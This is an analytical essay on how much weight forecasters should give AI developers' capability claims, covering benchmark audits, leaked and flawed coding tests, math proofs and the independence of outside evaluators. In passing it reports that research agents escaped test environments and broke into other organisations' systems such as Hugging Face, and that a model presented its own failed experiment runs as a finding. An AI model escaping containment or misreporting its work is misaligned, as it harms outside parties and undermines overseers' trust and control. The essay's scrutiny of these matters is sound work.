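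These figures show only how often a bias could arise, because Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether papers with company authors reported more favourable results. They also don't assume that a conflict of interest is a problem in itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines the effects of funding on citations. It reports that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations, draw on a narrower circle of work and favour recent research. Neither study provides an AI equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27.

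Such papers could be biased even if the researchers were honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists who already hold views that suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. Those scientists publish more and win promotion, so their views become more common in the field. A forecaster could therefore believe that every AI researcher is sincere and still have reason to discount a consensus that company funding had shaped in this way.

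### Which industry does AI resemble?

The main argument for comparing AI with tobacco and oil is that the companies control the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the technology industry's position to one in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had legal reasons to keep it private. They expect technology companies to obstruct research on their products' harms much as tobacco and oil companies did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also draws on earlier work that found close similarities between tobacco companies' influence on health research and technology companies' influence on AI research.

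These comparisons are mostly about harm, whereas AI timelines depend mostly on capability. Tobacco companies could falsely deny for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, because the disease takes decades to develop and has other causes. AI developers announce what their products can do, and if one says that its new model can repair software, customers can try it on their own software within days.

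Drugs are harder to judge from experience than AI models are. With an effect size of 0.31, many patients on placebo do better than many patients on the drug, so neither patients nor their doctors could have noticed that journals were exaggerating the benefit by a third. AI users can't detect a difference of one or two points on a benchmark either, but they can tell whether a model finishes a job that its predecessor could not. So a false claim that a released model is a large advance would probably mislead people less than the drug studies suggest.

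No regulator holds a complete set of AI developers' results on unreleased models or internal productivity. Drug companies reported selectively in journals even though the FDA had all their main trials on file. An AI developer that reports selectively on a private test is less likely to be caught, so a discount based on drug research may be too small for these claims.

A developer has some reason not to exaggerate what an unreleased model can do, because outsiders can test the model if it is released. That reason doesn't apply to a claim that its staff work four times as fast with AI, because it never has to let outsiders test its staff.

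How far these findings apply to AI developers therefore depends on the claim. Published scores for released models need a smaller discount than sponsored drug trials. For private scores, the drug-trial discount is a reasonable minimum, and it reduces a ratio of 4 to about 2. When a developer under criticism assures the public that its models are safe, the tobacco research is the better guide, and the assurance alone should change a forecast very little.

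## How well have developers' claims held up when checked?

When outsiders repeat the tests behind developers' published scores, they usually get nearly the same numbers. Developers have been less reliable when interpreting those scores or predicting what comes next. They have sometimes claimed too much, but some claims that sounded like hype turned out to be too modest.

### Scores on a public test

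Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with independent scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch chose the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had also tested.

| Model | Developer | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
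| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

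Epoch divided the difference between each published score and its own by the standard error of its own score, which measures how far that score might be off by chance. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The largest was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, so no published score differed significantly from Epoch's.

The test could not have detected a small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have added about 4 to 6 points to a score before the difference became statistically significant. OpenAI gained 1.5 points for GPT-4o on another exam by changing the prompt style, and a difference of that size would have been far too small to detect.

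Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the seven reported scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1. These results would be very unlikely if developers routinely added five points. They fit an average exaggeration of one or two points slightly better than none, but an error of that size would hardly affect a timeline, since almost 39 points separate Mistral Large, from July 2024, and Grok 4, from July 2025, in the same table.

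Epoch checked only one model per developer on one benchmark. Many outsiders run that benchmark, so a developer that inflated its score would expect someone to notice. The comparison is therefore good evidence about scores on well-known public tests but weak evidence about scores on tests that only the developer can run.

### How an accurate score can mislead

Two people can run the same benchmark on the same model and honestly report different scores. Epoch AI found that one model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings, a difference that could be due to chance on such a short test.

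The differences are larger when a model has to carry out a task with tools. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, moved GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported a gain of 23 percentage points on another test just from sending requests through its own interface instead of a standard one.

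Most technical faults lower a model's score. Epoch found that some companies hosting open-weight models cut answers off early or returned empty ones. So when an outsider's score is lower than the developer's, the outsider may have made the mistake.

The number of attempts also affects the reported score. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. On a set of such problems, a developer could truthfully report either figure, and only readers who checked the method would know which.

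A developer can also compare an accurate score with scores obtained under different conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, OpenAI used an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on the same chart ran under less favourable conditions. Users of OpenAI's products may well benefit from the adapter, so the score is defensible, but the chart makes the improvement over earlier models look larger than a like-for-like test would.

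Claims to be the best depend even more on the choice of test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed software engineering among the fields in which the model led. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, by subject. Astra came first overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. However, MindStudio reports that Astra leads on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, by about 57.9% to 55.8%.

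The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and law. It ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A company that picks its own tests can nearly always find one where it leads, so a forecaster learns more from the scores than from the ranking.

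### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the test itself is at fault. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as a more reliable version of an existing coding test. For each problem, the model receives a bug report or request from a real open-source project, along with the code from before the issue was addressed, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. For the next year and a half, developers routinely quoted scores on them when they launched a model.

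On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three repairs, but the description mentioned only one.

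The problems had also leaked, because the projects are public and developers had included the code, and often the solutions, in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that was not in the problem but appeared in the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and Google's model reproduced one solution when given only the problem's identification number.

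The flawed tests lowered scores while the leaks raised them. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If none of these can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The 31 nearly impossible problems added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Even readers who knew how honest the developers were could not have told how much of this rise came from models programming better.

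OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% of the problems broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

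If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken problems. Some of these had such lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Much of the rise from 23.3% was probably real, since the broken problems could account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained.

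In both episodes, OpenAI misjudged which test to trust, but neither suggests that developers misreported their scores. OpenAI found and published the tests' faults itself, which a company concerned only with appearances would have had little reason to do. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual problems, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the broken problems.

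Ganhotra also describes developers adding private tests to their launch posts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't explain what was in it. A private test is less likely to leak, but outsiders can't find its flaws by reading the questions, as they did, or could have done, with the public tests.

### Mathematical claims

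In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this a misrepresentation. The site marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

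GPT-5 had found forgotten papers, which is a useful skill. But a forecaster who believed the post would have concluded that AI could already do original mathematics at a professional level. The error was the word "unsolved", and specialists caught it quickly because OpenAI's staff had named the problems.

A year later OpenAI made a far larger claim, which held up far better. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

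OpenAI was more careful this time. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes the group as calling the papers "the beginning, not the completion". The company also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which lets readers correct for selection. Mowshowitz puts the number at about 4,000, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven.

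Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, but the true error rate could be higher than 0.4% because mathematicians haven't checked all the others. About 45% of the papers came with code in the proof-checking language Lean, and none of the withdrawn papers did. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that even papers with Lean code need a second look, because a computer can confirm that the code proves a statement but not that it is the right statement.

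Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers from 1 upwards. If you write it in Lean using the standard symbol for natural numbers, you accidentally include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

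On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct.

The communities could check the proof without taking Anthropic's word for anything. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so the company had no say over what it had to prove. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same output. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages,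 then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false theorem. The programs worked from an exported copy so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports results from MIT. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and one of the independent checkers finished in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but anyone uneasy about that can run the same programs without it.

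Even someone who believes nothing Anthropic says should therefore accept the theorem, but readers can still disagree about what the proof implies for timelines. The certificate doesn't show how much Alpöge guided Claude, what the work cost or how many attempts at other famous problems failed. Those details bear on how soon AI could do research alone, and readers still depend on Alpöge and Anthropic for them.

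### Work without an answer key

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. To find out how models do at ordinary office work, Epoch gave them some of its own. In the first full round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

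In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch's staff graded AI models' work as they would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra designed an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

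The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Their similar benchmark scores did not reflect how much they differed in usefulness for this work.

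These results are evidence against a conclusion readers might draw, that a model with near-perfect benchmark scores can replace a skilled employee. They do not show that any developer made a false claim, because none had promised a model that could work at Epoch unaided. OpenAI had said that Astra led in professional work, and in October Astra shared first place.

Epoch's test has weaknesses too. It has only eleven tasks, and the graders were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and the company now partly automates that step. Including the task would have raised the leaders' average from 65% to about 68% if they had scored 100% on it. As models master more tasks and Epoch removes them, the average will increasingly understate how much of the original work AI can do.

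### Predictions with dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. If he meant all code being written anywhere, the first prediction had failed when its deadline passed in September 2025. In October, even Google, a leading AI developer, said that AI generated nearly half of its code.

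Amodei defended the prediction the same month, saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Outsiders could not check this. A year later, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported a firmer figure for September 2026, taken from the company's securities filing.

| What "the code" means | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
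|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | Missed | Missed |
| Code at Anthropic | Met, according to Amodei | Unclear, since the filing gives "over 90%" six months later |

The second reading is generous, because Amodei did not limit the forecast to Anthropic when he made it. But someone who dismissed the prediction as sales talk would have been more wrong about AI companies than someone who believed it and allowed three times as long, so the sensible correction here was to assume a later date.

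Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast that erred the other way. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to figure out novel insights. The phrase is vague enough that a company could have declared success on thin evidence, but the forecast came true because new proofs of long-open problems satisfy any reasonable definition of "novel insights". It was also too modest, since few readers would have taken the phrase to include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

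Altman's next target is harder to score. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research assistant with the ability of an intern by September 2026. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra that month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Astra's mistake with the output limit in Epoch's test doesn't refute this, because a human intern could easily have made it too. The target is hard to score because OpenAI set the goal, built the model and announced that it had succeeded, and nobody had specified beforehand what an intern must be able to do.

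Three well-known predictions are too few to give a success rate for lab leaders, and people tend to remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. Todd's broader comparison found leaders slightly too optimistic and most outsiders too cautious. Neither the three predictions nor Todd's comparison justifies treating leaders' forecasts as evidence for the opposite, because a forecaster who had moved away from whatever Amodei and Altman predicted would have done worse than one who ignored them.

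### The record by type of claim

The claims in the table below differ too much to add together. The table also omits most private scores and productivity figures, which outsiders have rarely been able to check. An exception is Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. In its review, METR suggested that this statement was too modest.

| Type of claim | Number checked | How many held | Who checked |
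|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on GPQA Diamond | 8, including one from an outside tester | All 8, within the margin of error | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's recommendations of coding tests | 2 | Neither, for the strongest models | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead in software engineering | 1 | Depends on the test | Lee and others |
| "Unsolved" Erdős problems, 2025 | 10 | None, as announced | Thomas Bloom and other mathematicians |
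| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, 2026 | No full count, but about 250 have Lean code that states the main theorem | All but 3 of the 722 were still standing in mid-November | OpenAI and outside mathematicians |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1 | 1 | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland |
| Dated predictions by lab leaders | 3 | 1 held and was too modest, 1 was too early as worded, 1 is unclear | Partly the companies themselves |

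## Can outside evaluators and leaderboards be a source that both sides accept?

A forecaster who trusts OpenAI and one who doesn't can still agree about its models if both trust an outsider who has tested them. For the most important results, there may be no such outsider. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but outsiders could not have discovered or verified the incidents.

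### Five evaluators

Five organisations supply much of the outside evidence that forecasters use, and they differ in how much help they need from developers.

| Evaluator | What it tests | Who pays | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task AI can complete, and how fast AI research is going inside companies | Donors, though developers give it free use of their models | Nothing for tests of public models, but internal data and staff interviews for its company assessments |
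| Epoch AI | Scores on many benchmarks, including its own | Donors and commissioned work, some of it for OpenAI | Usually nothing beyond public access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and the safeguards against them | The British government | Early access, which companies grant voluntarily |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores, speed and price of models on the market | Subscribers and business customers | Usually nothing beyond public access |
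| LMArena | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | Investors and customers, including AI companies | Developers submit models, sometimes before release |

Anyone can pay to use a released model, so Epoch and Artificial Analysis can do most of their work without permission. METR and the UK institute, whose results are the most useful for forecasting timelines, depend most on developers' goodwill. They need a developer's cooperation for their most informative work, and the developer can refuse it next time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous.

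### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a developer's claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an evaluator then confirms it. The evaluator's test gives a positive result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the evaluator reached its result independently, the two reports together have a ratio of 4 × 9 = 36.

Suppose there is a probability *e* that the evaluator only repeats the developer's claims, for example because it reuses the developer's data or fears losing access.

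ratio for the evaluator's yes = (e + 0.9(1 − e)) / (e + 0.1(1 − e))

The last column of the table is for a reader who started at 25%, and whom the developer's claim alone had moved to 57%.

| Chance that the evaluator echoes the developer | Ratio for its confirmation | Ratio for both reports | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 36 | 92% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 19 | 86% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 11 | 79% |
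| 50% | 1.7 | 6.9 | 70% |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 57% |

Two readers can agree about the developer and the quality of the test, yet end up 22 percentage points apart because one thinks the evaluator is independent and the other thinks it echoes the developer half the time. Even a 10% chance that the evaluator echoes the developer cuts the likelihood ratio of its confirmation almost in half.

An evaluator that says "no" after the developer has said "yes", however, can't be echoing it, so the ratio is 1/9 for any value of *e* below 100%. Both readers would fall from 57% to 13%. People who disagree about an evaluator's independence should therefore agree about how to treat its findings against the developer. An evaluator that has contradicted developers in the past also gives everyone a reason to lower *e*.

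Confirmations, by contrast, make readers more suspicious of the evaluator, especially readers who doubted the claim. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is a pure echo. If this reader initially gave the claim a 25% chance of being true, a confirmation raises their suspicion of the evaluator to 64%. If they gave it a 75% chance, their suspicion rises only to 54%. Young and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with their own model, in which reasoners judged a group of sources to be less independent when the group's claim was less plausible. So an evaluator that confirms a surprising claim will lose some credibility with the doubters it most needs to persuade.

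Whether people reason this way is uncertain. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 participants to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that one expert had called arson. Participants could then consult a second expert who had read the first expert's report or one who had not. Most preferred the expert who had not read it, except when both new experts came from different companies and used different evidence from the first. But when participants read the two new reports, they changed their beliefs by about the same amount for each. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the study's design may explain this, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having seen one of them. If the result holds more widely, forecasters may ask for independent evaluators and then give a dependent one about as much weight.

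### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so they would not leak into training data. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored over 25%.

On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said its contract had prevented an earlier disclosure, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Epoch said it would hold back the solutions to about 50 problems to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the others.

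That check can catch only large differences. If a model solves half of the problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of 7 points. Even a score 15 points higher on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has would not be a statistically significant difference.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test, 15 points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used one with 290. With that many problems, the gap is about four standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed more computing power for each problem, or benefited from the different set of problems. The foundation behind ARC-AGI, another benchmark, confirmed that the released model was also different from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI staff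 said they had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, for less computing power, that was close to Epoch's.

A believer can reasonably conclude that 25% was a true score for an expensive system that nobody could buy, while a sceptic can reasonably reply that most people who heard "o3 scores 25%" thought it meant the product. The worry that OpenAI had trained on the answers looks weaker after the retest, since a model that had memorised most of the solutions should have scored far above 25%, let alone 10%. OpenAI could still have used the problems in subtler ways, such as deciding which training methods worked best.

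The episode damaged Epoch's reputation for openness but should have improved its reputation for independence, because Epoch published a result well below the headline figure from OpenAI, its funder. Someone who had expected Epoch to echo OpenAI half the time should have lowered that estimate.

Epoch also had to issue a corrected version of its own test, FrontierMath, in 2026. Errors in an answer key lower the strongest models' scores most. If 5% of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 95%, while a model that solved a tenth of the problems would lose only half a percentage point. A single trend line through scores from before and after the correction would therefore be misleading.

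### Llama 4 and LMArena

LMArena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley and later became a company. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on the LMArena leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers, and changed its rules. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

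Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

LMArena's votes were real and it calculated the ranking correctly, but Meta had chosen what the ranking measured. In the model above, this counts as partial echoing, even though nobody at LMArena acted dishonestly. A reader who treated the ranking as independent confirmation of Meta's claims about its new model would have given it far too much weight.

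At the end of April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4, Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena's practices. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release, and that developers could withhold scores they didn't like. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use the votes in this data to train models that suit the arena's users.

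They entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute, and the copies' ratings came out 17 points apart. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was. That difference corresponds to only about three extra wins in every hundred contests, but it can move a model several places where ratings are close.

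LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for a year, and that the study had undercounted open models and wrongly treated every variant as equally good in its simulation. Developers test several versions to find out which one people like best, and LMArena said users benefit when developers release that one.

Both sides have a point, because picking the best of 27 variants has two effects. Part of the winner's lead is luck, which disappears once enough people have voted on the released version. The rest is a real and lasting advantage in pleasing voters. The second effect matters more to a forecaster, because an answer can win votes by being friendly or well formatted without showing that the model is any closer to doing a researcher's job. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest too. But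 LMArena did not deny the private testing.

### A test maker with a new shareholder

An evaluator's independence can also change after it has made a test. In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

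Meta's stake can't have influenced questions written months earlier, and anyone can run the public ones. But it could influence what the exam's makers do later, such as revising questions or using the private set they keep to detect cheating. There is no sign that Meta has gained anything this way. Its rivals still took the conflict seriously, and news organisations reported that Google planned to stop buying data from Scale. Scale had a conflict of interest even before the deal, because the exam tested its customers' models.

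### Access to OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

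The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR.

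Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

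OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dismissals could make METR's work harder in either case. If employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will mostly hear what the company is happy for it to hear. A sceptic should then raise *e* for METR's future findings about OpenAI, even if METR's staff are entirely independent.

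OpenAI continued its work with METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models.

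In September, Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. Mowshowitz makes an exception for Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and so looks more like contract work.

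A bigger limitation for forecasting timelines is that none of the four organisations has been asked to check how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are or how quickly its research is moving. They will examine whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The same limitation applies to a government initiative. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House that each will hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to oversee its models' safety by 31 December 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

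The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The listed deadlines don't include one for publishing their findings either. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

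The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the problem for forecasters well. An auditor might see every internal record at Anthropic, but a reader learns from this only if different records would have led the auditor to publish a different statement. If the auditor would have written "we found no serious problems" either way, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

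### What each side would need

Sceptics think AI companies exaggerate, so they worry that an outside evaluator will confirm too many of the companies' claims. People who trust the companies worry instead that an evaluator with a week of access will miss what a model can do.

Sceptics care most about evaluators' funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Epoch's work on FrontierMath would have been hard to reconcile with the rule on other business. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the forum's detailed standard has serious loopholes. The standard covers evaluators' current employment but not recent jobs or pending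 job offers, allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which makes a similar attack, objected that people with the right expertise are rare, so some will inevitably move between companies and evaluators. They thought evaluators' fear of losing access to models was a much better criticism than their personal ties. That seems right for forecasting, because a threat to withdraw access gives an evaluator a reason to change a particular finding, while a friendship or a former job may not.

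Donations don't remove every conflict of interest either. Many people who fund evaluators do so because they fear advanced AI, and they may find a report of rapid progress more useful than one of slow progress. A sceptic could therefore suspect an evaluator of the same bias as the companies, even if it takes no money from them.

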